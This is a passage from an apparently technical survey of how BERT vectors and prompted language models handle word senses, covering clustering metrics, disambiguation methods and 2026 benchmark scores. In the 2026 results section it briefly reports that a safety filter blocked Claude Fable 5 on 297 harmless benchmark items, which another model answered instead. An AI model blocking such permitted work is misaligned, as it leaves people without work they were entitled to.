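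Other plots need more caution. UMAP, another common method, tries to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the width of a gap between clusters means little. *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (Abdine, Kamal Eddine and colleagues, 2022) illustrates five clusters for "bank" by plotting the average vector of each. This plot would show five separate points even if the occurrences in those clusters overlapped heavily.

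### Two scores that can disagree

The adjusted Rand index scores clusters by looking at pairs of occurrences. Let $N$ be the number of pairs in total, $n_c$ the number of pairs that share a cluster, $n_s$ the number that share a sense, and $n_{cs}$ the number that share both. Chance alone would be expected to produce $E=n_c n_s/N$ pairs of the last kind, and the index is

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{n_{cs}-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_c+n_s)-E}$$

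It is 1 when the clusters match the senses exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

The B-cubed F-score combines precision and recall computed for each occurrence. An occurrence's precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense. Its recall is the share of occurrences with that sense that are in its cluster. Both counts include the occurrence itself. Averaging precision and recall over all occurrences gives $P$ and $R$, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

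A word might have ten occurrences, nine with sense A and one with sense B, all placed in one cluster. Each A occurrence then has a precision of 0.9 and the B occurrence has 0.1, so the average precision is 0.82. Recall is 1 for every occurrence. Together these give a B-cubed score of 0.90. All 45 pairs of occurrences share a cluster, and 36 of them also share a sense. Since 36 is also the number expected by chance, the adjusted Rand index is 0.

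| Clusters | Precision | Recall | B-cubed | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Five A / four A and the B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Eight A / one A and the B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The even split in the second row also matches the senses no better than chance, so the adjusted Rand index is again 0. B-cubed falls to 0.67 because the split puts uses of sense A in different clusters. K-means can easily produce such a split if the nine A sentences differ more from one another than from the B sentence.

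The third row comes close to isolating the rare sense. Its adjusted Rand index is 0.52, but its B-cubed score is lower than that of a single cluster. A program that detects a rare sense imperfectly can therefore score lower on B-cubed than one that makes no distinctions. This is reasonable if the aim is to sort a whole corpus with few errors, but someone looking for rare senses would prefer the third row.

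### Separable senses without clusters

Senses can occupy different regions of the vector space without forming clusters. For example, points might be spread evenly over a square, with the left half labelled A and the right half B. A classifier trained on the labels will find the boundary, but a clustering algorithm, which doesn't use labels, will not, because there is no gap between the halves.

Yenicelik and colleagues tested both properties on the last layer of BERT. For separability, they trained a linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary, on the two most common senses of each of the words "was", "one" and "is". They balanced the senses, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 74 percent of the time with the vectors reduced to 10 dimensions, and 89 percent of the time with 100 dimensions. They chose these words, which are odd ones for studying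 ambiguity, because SemCor has enough examples of each, but they report similar results for other words.

The clustering results were much weaker. With default settings, none of the algorithms found distinct clusters. Yenicelik and colleagues then ran 300 trials with different settings for each of five algorithms. The best algorithm reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.457, and the other four reached between 0.170 and 0.316. Even the best score is well below the 0.7 that they regard as a significant overlap, and it probably overstates the algorithm's performance because it is the highest from so many trials.

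Yenicelik and colleagues' clusters for "arms" suggest that the vectors contain more than word sense. One cluster has the weapons sense, as in "arms race". Three others divide the broad sense of arms as limbs: a handcuffed woman's arms, those of someone sweeping a man up to kiss him, and the robotic arms of a space shuttle. The researchers think these three differ in sentiment, but one example sentence per cluster is weak evidence for that, and the examples also differ in subject matter.

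A classifier can succeed where clustering fails because it learns which dimensions distinguish the senses and ignores the rest, while clustering has no way to pick out those dimensions. BERT's vectors can therefore contain enough information about senses for a classifier to succeed, even if they are not organised by sense and form poor clusters.

### One cluster per lemma

The simplest baseline for sense induction puts all of a lemma's occurrences in one cluster. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) reports that none of the unsupervised systems tested beat this baseline on text with natural sense frequencies.

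This problem did not show up in earlier tests because they concentrated on ambiguous words. In ordinary text many words have only one sense, and a program has to discover which ones. The two most popular tests came from SemEval, a series of competitions for language programs. The 2010 test used 100 lemmas with an average of 3.8 senses, and the 2013 test used 50 lemmas, most with exactly 100 sentences each.

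Mosolova and colleagues therefore drew nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from the lemmas that occur at least twice in SemCor, and kept all their occurrences. Half of the material was for development, meaning that the researchers could use it to tune the systems, and half for the final test. The test half has 15,445 occurrences of 1,287 lemmas, with an average of 1.9 senses per lemma. The labels still follow WordNet's divisions, on which people often disagree. (Sketch Engine's *CoNLL-2025* competition avoids relying on one inventory by comparing clusters with groupings made by several people.)

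The strongest earlier system was PolyLM, which Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer (2021), in *PolyLM*, trained from scratch as a smaller relative of BERT. It stores eight sense vectors for each common word and treats the probability of a word as the sum of the probabilities of its senses:

$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_{s\in S_w}p(s\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the context and $S_w$ is the set of senses of word $w$. Training also rewards the model for giving most of the probability to one sense in each context, so unneeded senses end up with almost none in any context. The model assigns each new occurrence to its most probable sense, which serves as the cluster.

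The other systems were a BERT-based version of Amrami and Goldberg's substitute method, direct clustering of BERT's vectors, and three prompted language models. The table gives B-cubed scores out of 100 on the development half.

| System | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per lemma | 65.7 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 73.6 |
| PolyLM (large) | 68.5 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative clustering | 65.8 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 71.1 |
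| Substitute clustering | 65.2 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.7 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| One cluster per occurrence | 25.5 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 24.1 |

Several systems beat the baseline of one cluster per word on verbs, but the baseline scores highest on nouns and adjectives. Verbs average 2.4 senses each, so a single cluster is wrong more often for them than for nouns and adjectives, which average about 1.7.

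The way the programs chose the number of clusters partly explains their lower scores. For agglomerative clustering, Mosolova and colleagues used the silhouette, which splits the occurrences of every lemma with three or more into at least two clusters. This can only lower the B-cubed score of a lemma with one sense. X-means, a relative of k-means that can return a single cluster, raised BERT-large's score on nouns from 72.3 to 74.8 but lowered it on verbs from 65.8 to 63.2.

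A test by Garí Soler and Apidianaki bears on whether BERT's vectors can show which words should stay in one cluster. Their classifier used the cosines between ten occurrences of a word to decide whether the word had one sense or several, and was right 79 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the word's frequency was right 77 percent of the time, a difference of two or three words out of the 126 tested.

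When Mosolova and colleagues added up to 150 unlabelled sentences per lemma from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, BERT-large rose from 71.1 to 73.6 on the development half, level with the baseline. They suggest that the extra sentences fill in links between similar uses. These sentences may also weaken the effect of the two-cluster minimum, because they can form the second cluster while the scored occurrences all stay in the first. On the test half, this system scored 74.0, the baseline 74.4 and PolyLM 72.7. Mosolova and colleagues did not test whether the 0.4 gap between their system and the baseline could be due to chance, so it is safer to treat the two as equal.

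The choice of score also matters. On normalised mutual information, which measures how much an occurrence's cluster reveals about its sense, PolyLM beat the baseline on the development half by 33.6 to 28.1. Mosolova and colleagues prefer B-cubed because normalised mutual information does not penalise splitting one sense into several clusters. That is a good reason when the aim is to label a corpus, but it means the B-cubed result reflects how useful the clusters are and does not show that the vectors lack information about senses.

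The language models are all from 2024, so their results are not a guide to what current models can do. The models had to give a sense identifier for each sentence in a numbered list of sentences containing a lemma. With more than about 300 sentences, the Llama models often stopped early, repeated one answer or produced irrelevant text. GPT-4o did not have this problem, but all three models occasionally added explanations, output a request for a list of senses or did not do the task. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well they could return a long list in a fixed format. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score on verbs in the table, although Mosolova and colleagues ran a compressed version to fit their hardware.

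Only systems that used Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, beat the baseline. The best scored 76.0 on the test half. Its BERT model had extra training on Wiktionary's example sentences, a method that the same researchers describe in *Injecting Wiktionary to improve token-level contextual representations using contrastive learning* (2024). This training pulls together the vectors of examples that share a sense and pushes others apart. The system also added those examples to the sentences it had to cluster, kept examples of the same sense together, and took the number of clusters from the number of senses in Wiktionary.

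The number of senses made a large difference. On the development half, the best system scored 75.7 with Wiktionary's number of senses and 73.8, almost the same as the baseline, when the silhouette was used to choose the number instead. Much of the dictionary's contribution was therefore the number of senses to look for, which the silhouette had not reliably recovered from the vectors.

### What the clusters follow

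When clusters don't match senses, they must reflect something else about the sentences. *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations* (Yavas, 2024) uses nouns and verbs from SemCor to try to identify what that is.

Yavas used people's ratings of how related a word's senses are to sort the senses into 19 homonymous groups, whose senses are far apart in meaning, and 39 polysemous groups, whose senses are close. The cut-off for homonymy is looser than the usual definition, so it includes "ask" in the senses of requesting something and asking a question, which most people would call related. Yavas used the same number of sentences for each sense and gave k-means the correct number of senses.

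Under these favourable conditions, clusters from BERT's last layer had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.68 for homonymous groups and 0.36 for polysemous ones. Agreement on homonyms rose steeply between the third and fifth layers, while agreement on polysemous groups rose more gradually.

Yavas then trained a linear classifier to predict each occurrence's cluster from simple features of the sentence, and a second classifier to predict its sense from the same features. The features were the words in the sentence, the target word's inflection, grammatical role and position, and the parts of speech of its neighbours. Only ten groups, five of each kind, had enough sentences for this.

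On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.82 for clusters and 0.76 for senses. The scores were 0.87 and 0.80 for homonymous groups, and 0.78 and 0.72 for polysemous groups. Yavas takes the difference as a sign that the clusters depend on features that have little to do with senses. However, the clusters were easier to predict in only seven groups, while the senses were easier in two and one was a tie. The clusters should also have some advantage whatever they represent, because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, while the people who chose the sense labels could draw on the surrounding text and general knowledge, and sometimes made mistakes.

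The classifiers predicted clusters slightly better with only the ten most useful features for each group, at 0.85, than with all the features. Ten features picked at random gave 0.39, but that is a weak comparison because each group had roughly 700 to 1,700 features, most of them words that occur in very few sentences. The selected features themselves are more informative. Of the 100 in Yavas's list, 31 are function words such as "the" and "might", 26 are the parts of speech of neighbouring words, and only 19 are content words. The remaining 24 are inflections, grammatical roles, positions and punctuation marks.

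Two of the groups show how much results can vary between words. For "foot" as a body part and as a unit of length, the clusters matched the senses perfectly. The features selected for the unit included the word "inch" and a number directly before the target, and those for the body part included a pronoun or determiner such as "his" or "the". For "ask", the adjusted Rand index was only 0.16. The selected features were the words "go" and "and", the verb's base form, and its position as the sixth word of the sentence, none of which has much to do with whether someone is making a request or asking a question. The classifier for senses scored 0.81 on "ask", so the sentences did contain better cues, but the clusters didn't reflect them.

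The perfect score for "foot" isn't evidence that the embeddings capture meaning, though, because a method that used only the word before "feet" could have produced similar clusters.

Other clusters mixed senses for purely grammatical reasons. Past-tense uses of "indicate" clustered together, whether statistics indicated something or a man indicated it by saying so. Yavas also found irrelevant features that helped by accident. The word "other" predicted a cluster of "time" because it occurred in sentences with one of the senses of "time".

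Yavas concludes that most of the features behind the clusters are irrelevant to word senses. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since it comes from ten sense groups and one older model, the smaller version of BERT, and the classifiers had only about 14 to 70 test sentences per group. Yavas also decided by hand which features were relevant, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, a following preposition often does distinguish two senses of a verb. Above all, a feature that predicts a cluster need not have caused it. Being the sixth word may correlate with some other property of the sentence, and BERT may be responding to that property instead.

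### Taking out grammar and spelling

A better test of causes is to remove a feature and see whether the clusters change. Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2024) did this with inflection and grammatical role in *Improving Word Sense Induction through Adversarial Forgetting of Morphosyntactic Information*. They trained a small network to rewrite BERT's vectors so that a second network, trained to detect the unwanted feature, would fail. A third network was trained to recover the word from the rewritten vector, which kept the first from erasing everything.

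To check the result, the researchers trained new classifiers on the rewritten vectors. Accuracy at detecting inflection fell from 89.1 to 75.9 percent, about halfway to the 62.1 percent achieved by always guessing the most common form. Accuracy for grammatical role fell from 85.0 to 72.1 percent, close to the 70.2 percent possible with static vectors. After either change, clusters of SemCor nouns and verbs matched the senses better, even though grammatical role is sometimes a useful clue to a word's sense.

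This is stronger evidence than Yavas's classifiers provide, because the researchers changed the vectors. But removing inflection also made the word harder to recover, so the network had altered more than that one feature. The researchers also removed information about position, but excluded the resulting vectors, which behaved unexpectedly in clustering. A newer method, *LANE* (2025), addresses the problem during training, using examples meant to make the vector reflect the target word instead of the whole sentence.

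Changing the sentence before BERT processes it gives a cleaner experiment. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) replaced only the target word with its lemma, so that "planes" became "plane". They were studying how word meanings change over time, using English and German sentences from two periods. People had already grouped the sentences by meaning. The researchers clustered BERT's vectors and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with these human groups and with groups based only on the word's exact form.

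| | Word form, original | Word form, with lemma | Senses, original | Senses, with lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, layer 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| English, layer 12 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| German, layer 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| German, layer 12 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In the first layer, the English clusters did little more than group occurrences by the word's form, such as singular or plural. Even in the last layer, they matched form about three times as closely as sense. Using the lemma instead removed most of this effect, which shows that the target word's form caused it. Laicher and colleagues found that the word's position and proper names in the sentence had much less influence.

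But agreement with the senses improved only slightly, to 0.16. Inflection strongly influenced the clusters, but removing it did not produce clusters organised by sense. The scores are much lower than Yavas's partly because Laicher and colleagues neither balanced the senses nor told the algorithm how many there were. Some of the sentences were also old, while BERT's training text is mostly modern.

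A change in spelling can look like a change in meaning. The German word for a farm implement was once spelled "Ackergeräth" and is now "Ackergerät". BERT's clusters largely separated the two spellings, and the older one occurs mostly in the earlier texts. A program that compares clusters between periods could therefore report a new sense where only the spelling had changed. When lemmas replaced the original forms, the correlation between the program's estimates of change and people's judgements rose from 0.12 to 0.62 in German, using the last layer. In English it fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.17.

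## Matching occurrences to dictionary senses

Clustering leaves the researcher to work out what each group of occurrences means. In word sense disambiguation, a program instead chooses a sense for each occurrence from a dictionary's fixed list, usually WordNet's. If the program answers every item, its score is the percentage it gets right.

Programs for this task have information that clustering algorithms lack. The test normally supplies the target word's lemma and part of speech, so the program chooses from that word's listed senses. The program may also have occurrences that people have labelled with senses, or the glosses that define those senses. The four methods below use different combinations of this information.

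| Method | Labelled occurrences | Glosses | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest labelled occurrence | Yes | No | Yes |
| One vector per sense | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Pair of encoders | Yes, for training | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted language model | None or a few | Yes | Yes |

A sense-matching method should beat the most-frequent-sense baseline, which scores about 65 percent on the standard English tests. This baseline ignores the surrounding words and always picks each word's most common sense in SemCor.

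### The nearest labelled occurrence

The simplest method compares a new occurrence with old ones. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, carried it out as follows:

1. Run BERT on every labelled sentence and store the target word's vector together with its sense label.
2. Compute BERT's vector for the new occurrence in the same way.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between this vector and each stored vector for the same lemma.
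4. Give the new occurrence the label of the most similar one, or let the $k$ most similar vote.

Voting disadvantages rare senses. Suppose the labelled data contains 50 occurrences of sense A and two of sense B. With ten votes, sense A wins at least eight to two, even if both examples of sense B are the closest matches. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore limited the number of votes to the number of examples of the word's rarest sense, two in this example.

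Two older tests came with their own labelled training sentences for each word. Giving each occurrence the sense of its single nearest neighbour among the BERT vectors for those sentences scored 76.1 and 78.6 percent, compared with 54.8 and 59.0 for always choosing the most frequent sense. The same procedure scored between 65 and 71 with vectors from ELMo and Flair, two contextual models that don't use transformers. All three models had the same sentences and labels, so BERT's advantage must come from its vectors.

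The method did much worse on running text, where the labelled examples came from other sources. With SemCor as the training data, it scored 59.8 on a test with fine-grained senses, compared with 48.4 for the baseline and 71.4 for the best system of the time. SemCor has about seven examples per word and sense, while the training set for the test on which the method scored 78.6 has more than 30. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that with few examples, something other than the target word's sense is more likely to determine which sentence is nearest. BERT's vectors are most alike when whole sentences are similar in topic and structure, so a shared topic may produce correct matches as well as wrong ones.

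The method also can't choose a sense that has no labelled example, and SemCor covers only about 16 percent of WordNet's senses.

### One vector per sense

Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, replaced the stored occurrences with one vector for each sense and found a way to cover all of WordNet. They called the method LMMS. If SemCor has $n$ occurrences of sense $s$, with BERT vectors $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the vector for the sense is their average:

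$$v_s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

If a sense has no labelled occurrences, the program builds its vector from those of related senses. It first averages the vectors of synonyms that share the sense. If there are none, it averages the vectors of senses under the same broader term, so a sense of "pug" with no examples could get the average for other kinds of dog. If that isn't possible either, it uses the average for one of WordNet's 45 broad categories, such as animals.

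These three steps raised coverage from 16 to 27, 75 and finally 100 percent of senses. The combined score on five standard tests rose from 68.9 to 73.8. Some of this gain comes from having an answer where there was none before. The borrowed vectors contain little information about the particular sense, so they can work only where a rough indication, such as "some kind of animal", is enough to rule out the word's other senses.

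Loureiro and Jorge then added the glosses. They ran BERT on each gloss together with the sense's synonyms, averaged the vectors of all the words, and appended the result to the sense vector. To compare an occurrence with this double-length vector, they joined the occurrence's vector to a copy of itself and took the cosine. The score rose to 75.4. Gloss vectors alone scored 58.7, below the most-frequent-sense baseline. BERT's vector for a word in use is evidently not very close to the average of its vectors for the words that define it.

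Without the lemma and part of speech to shortlist senses, the program had to choose among all 206,949 senses in WordNet, and its score fell from 75.4 to 35.1. With gloss vectors alone, it fell from 58.7 to 6.1. BERT's vector for an occurrence is therefore often closer to the vector for a sense of another word than to the vector for the correct sense. Some of these errors may be harmless, because WordNet lists a sense separately for each synonym and the method can give synonyms nearly identical vectors. But adding static fastText vectors, which mostly reflect a word's spelling, raised the score to 66.0, so much of what the contextualised vector lacked was information about which word it belonged to.

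In this method, a correct match shows that the vector is closer to the right sense than to the word's other senses. This can be much easier than identifying the sense. If one sense of a word belongs to finance and the other to rivers, almost any trace of the sentence's topic in the vector is enough to produce a correct match.

Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge*, used the same sense vectors to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their program assigned a sense to each occurrence and checked whether the two senses matched. It was right 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

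### Training vectors to match glosses

The low score for gloss vectors left open whether training could make them more useful. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders*, trained two copies of BERT for this purpose. One copy, the context encoder, reads the sentence and produces a vector $r_w$ for the target word. The other, the gloss encoder, reads a gloss and produces a vector $r_s$ for the sense. The score for each sense on the shortlist is the dot product

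$$\phi(w,s)=r_w\cdot r_s$$

and the program chooses the sense with the highest score. In "She planted the tree", for example, it compares the vector for "planted" with a separate vector for each gloss of the verb "plant".

Training uses SemCor's 226,036 labelled occurrences and tries to make the following quantity small, where $s$ is the correct sense and $S_w$ is the shortlist:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,s)=-\phi(w,s)+\log\sum_{s'\in S_w}\exp\phi(w,s')$$

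The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct sense. If a word has two senses and the correct one scores 5 while the other scores 3, this probability is $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, or about 0.88. Training adjusts both encoders to push the probability towards 1, so the vectors of an occurrence and its correct gloss come to point in similar directions.

The system, BEM, scored 79.0 on the five standard tests. The table breaks this score down by how common the correct sense is, and its last column covers senses that never occur in the training data.

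| System | All | Commonest sense | Other senses | Unseen senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet's first sense | 65.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| Classifier on unmodified BERT | 73.7 | 94.9 | 37.0 | 53.6 |
| BEM | 79.0 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 68.9 |
| BEM, senses given equal weight | 77.6 | 89.5 | 57.0 | 71.8 |

Accuracy fell well below the overall scores when the correct answer was not the word's most common sense. In these cases, a classifier trained on BERT's vectors was right only 37 percent of the time, and BEM only slightly more than half the time. This is partly because the training data has few examples of the rarer senses. In SemCor, two of the ten senses of "plant" account for 90 percent of its occurrences, and half the senses don't occur at all. Giving each sense equal weight during training improved accuracy on the rarer senses but reduced it more on the common ones, so the overall score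 fell.

BEM's result doesn't apply directly to BERT's original vectors because training changed them. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how much training each encoder mattered. On a smaller test, the full system scored 74.5, compared with 70.1 when the context encoder was left unchanged, 68.1 when the gloss encoder was left unchanged, and 54.5 for the most-frequent-sense baseline. So a trained gloss encoder could match BERT's unmodified vectors for occurrences fairly well. Those vectors already largely contained the needed information, but using it took thousands of labelled examples.

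### Asking a language model to choose

A prompted language model can do the same task with no training on labelled senses. The researcher gives it the sentence, the target word and a list of definitions, and asks it to pick a definition. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, use the sentence "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The choices for "building" include a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, and the people inside. The model writes out its chosen definition, and a program matches this text to the list by counting shared words.

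One study tested 16 models on 4,917 occurrences whose labels Maru and colleagues had revised in 2022. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 82.3, or 83.2 when the prompt included three solved examples. ConSeC, a transformer trained for the task, scored 83.0, and the most-frequent-sense baseline was 65.2. GPT-4o had a clearer advantage on a smaller test with text from 42 subject areas, where it scored 76.8 against 56.6 for ConSeC. None of the correct answers in that test is the first sense listed in WordNet, so a program that favours common senses does badly on it.

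Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded and how it presents the senses. Across 20 wordings of the prompt, the average score of six models ranged from 58.6 to 63.9 on a development test. *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o was right 79 percent of the time when the prompt identified each sense by related words, and 85 percent of the time when it used written definitions.

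An expert in word meaning scored 91 percent on 400 of the English items, compared with 82.5 percent for GPT-4o. In a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street" as a van roared through the intersection, GPT-4o wrongly chose the sense of "start" that means jumping in surprise or alarm. The rest of the scene suits that sense, but "to cross" rules it out. One would expect this kind of error from a method that relies on a sentence's general topic, though a single example can't show that GPT-4o usually works this way.

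Meconi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to explain in their own words what a target word meant in its sentence, without the shortlist of definitions. Human judges accepted up to 98 percent of the explanations, so the models don't need a list to produce a suitable definition. This figure isn't comparable with the 82.3, because an explanation can be acceptable without making all the distinctions that WordNet makes.

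### Scores in 2026

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on a further revision of the same data, which contains 4,861 occurrences. Their main prompt includes the five sentences before the target sentence and the one after it. For each sense, it lists the gloss, with synonyms and example sentences where WordNet has them. The model answers with the number of a sense.

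GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 95.6 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 95.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.9. The differences between the three are too small to rule out chance. A safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 297 items, which Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. SANDWiCH, the best earlier system trained for the task, scored 85.2, and the most-frequent-sense baseline scored 61.6. Philippov and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and a medium-effort version of GPT-5.5, which scored 95.2, on 14 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 on 1 July. All three companies have since released newer models.

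Small models can still do poorly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8, below the baseline, although it had scored 73.3 in the study by Meconi and colleagues. The labels changed too little between the two studies to explain the gap. The answer format is a more likely reason, since the model had to give a definition in one study and a number in the other.

### The same answers under different labels

Some of the rise to 95 percent comes from corrections to the test. Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers from each system against three sets of labels: the original, the 2022 revision by Maru and colleagues, and their own.

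| System | Original labels | 2022 revision | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Always the commonest sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

SANDWiCH scores slightly higher than all three language models under the original labels, but about ten points lower than them under the newest ones. The systems' answers were the same in both comparisons. Many of the language models' answers had been marked wrong because the labels were wrong.

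For example, the reviewers changed the label for "week" in "for the past week" from "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday" to any period of seven days. In a report that American companies won stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields", they changed the label for "fields" from enclosed farmland to the sense that covers oil fields, which all three language models had already predicted.

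Models helped to decide which labels people would review. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and an item went to review if at least six of them disagreed with the 2022 label. This selected 363 of the 4,917 items. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each without seeing the old label or one another's answers. Where at least two agreed, their choice became the label. They changed 211 labels this way, and the researchers removed 56 items that had no agreed answer. (Even these experts often disagreed about WordNet's finer senses, and scores were higher with coarser ones.)

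This procedure favours GPT-5.5. Nobody reviewed the items where it agreed with a wrong label, so a correction could remove one of its apparent errors but hardly ever reveal a new one. The review screen also highlighted the senses proposed by the old label and the automatic systems, without showing the source of each. This may have influenced the three reviewers, one of whom is a co-author of the study.

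Philippov and colleagues acknowledge the bias and offer some checks. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection, so it can't have influenced which items went to review, yet the last revision raised its score by 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. When five other families of models answered the 4,554 items that nobody had reviewed, they unanimously disagreed with only 16 labels. These checks make it unlikely that the corrections merely reflect GPT-5.5's tendencies. They are weaker evidence against errors that all the models share, which only a human review of randomly chosen items could measure.

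The 2022 labels avoid the problem because they are older than all these models. On those labels the best language model scored 92.1 and SANDWiCH 86.1, so the language models' lead doesn't depend on the latest corrections. The same labels allow a rough comparison with Meconi and colleagues, whose best score was 83.2. About nine points of the rise since then come from newer models and a fuller prompt, and another three or four from the 2026 corrections. The prompt probably accounts for little of the nine points, since GPT-5.5 lost only one point with a minimal prompt without surrounding sentences or synonyms.

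Errors in training labels also explain part of the older systems' weakness on rare senses. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, and it disagreed with 21 percent of the original labels. They then retrained three systems on the new labels without changing the systems' design. BEM's score rose from 77.2 to 83.3 on the 2022 labels. Across the three systems, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on items whose correct answer was not WordNet's first sense, and fell by up to three points on the others. It seems the people who labelled SemCor chose the first sense too often and the systems learned to do the same. Nobody has checked the new training labels by hand, but the systems improved on tests that people had labelled independently.

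### Ruling out shortcuts

A model could score well above chance by always choosing the first definition, because WordNet usually lists a word's most common sense first. To test whether models did this, Philippov and colleagues put the definitions in random order and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This reduced the share of items whose first definition was correct from 62 to 25 percent. Across five models, accuracy fell by an average of 0.23 points. The largest drop was 0.76, for Claude Opus 4.8, and two models improved slightly. The models chose the same sense under both orders about 96 percent of the time.

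Position therefore explains almost none of these scores. It mattered more for the older models that Meconi and colleagues tested, which lost an average of 1.8 points when the order was random. GPT-4o lost one point, but the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 56.3 to 40.4.

Listing the senses in random order doesn't remove what a model has learned about which ones are common, but that knowledge can explain only part of the scores. The most common sense is wrong for 38.4 percent of the 4,861 items, and GPT-5.5 was wrong on 4.4 percent of all items. Even if all its errors were on items with a less common answer, it would still be right on 88 percent of those items. BEM originally scored 52.6 on less common senses, though on somewhat different data. *Inspicio* (2026), a study of sense retrieval for historical languages, notes that even the strongest systems remain imperfect on rare senses,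 but in English this weakness is now much smaller than it was in 2020. The standard test also can't show much about very rare senses, since few of them appear in ordinary text.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the test sentences and their older labels have been public for years. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model repeating memorised labels would have lost points when the labels changed. Instead, the 2026 revision turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only five from right to wrong. This is weak evidence against memorisation by GPT-5.5, since those items went to review because its answers differed from the published labels. The argument is somewhat stronger for Claude Fable 5, which gained 177 items and lost 17, though models trained on similar text may differ from the published labels on the same items.

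New test material is a better check for memorisation. Meconi and colleagues labelled 5,549 occurrences in 1,000 sentences from news sources and found that GPT-4o scored 84.3 on them, two points higher than on the old test, so its earlier score can't have depended much on memorised answers. Models released about two years later would need a similar test to establish the same, but the result makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the 2026 scores too.

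A program could also take a shortcut by matching words in the sentence to words in the definitions. Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that Lesk used this method to disambiguate words in 1986, choosing the sense whose gloss shares the most words with the text around the target. If a sentence about a river bank and one of the glosses both contain "water", a program can match the two without working out what "bank" means. It can also match related words, such as "river" in the sentence and "water" in the gloss. Shuffling the definitions doesn't remove this cue, because their wording stays the same.

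Exact overlap is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 95 percent. Counting shared words was far less accurate in the test by Kober and colleagues, although they compared sentences with each other, not with glosses. Association between related words is a more serious possibility. A high score on ordinary text can't rule it out, because the sense that fits the topic is usually the correct one. To test for it, a researcher needs sentences in which the topic suggests one sense but the word has another.

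### How much depends on the target word's vector

A model's answer to a prompt, even when accurate, is poor evidence about the target word's vector. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, discussed earlier, argues that prompting tests show what a model outputs, but not whether its vectors already separate the senses.

A left-to-right model can choose the correct dictionary sense of a word even if its vector for that word doesn't distinguish between the senses. In "I went to the bank for fishing", the vector for "bank" can't reflect the word "fishing", because "fishing" comes later. If the list of definitions follows the sentence, the model can still use "fishing" when it processes the list and chooses an answer.

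The methods that compare vectors provide more direct evidence, but they too might work mainly from the rest of the sentence. Philippov and colleagues built a modern version of BEM, again with one encoder for the sentence and one for the glosses, and replaced the target word's vector with a single vector for the whole passage. Accuracy fell by almost nine points, and by about nine in a version based on the original BERT. The full system had scored between 80 and 91 percent, depending on the test and the training labels, so the passage vector and a shortlist of the word's glosses were enough for most items. The drop shows that the target's own vector adds something, though part of the loss may arise because the passage vector mixes in information about every other word.

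## Human judgements and the limits of dictionary senses

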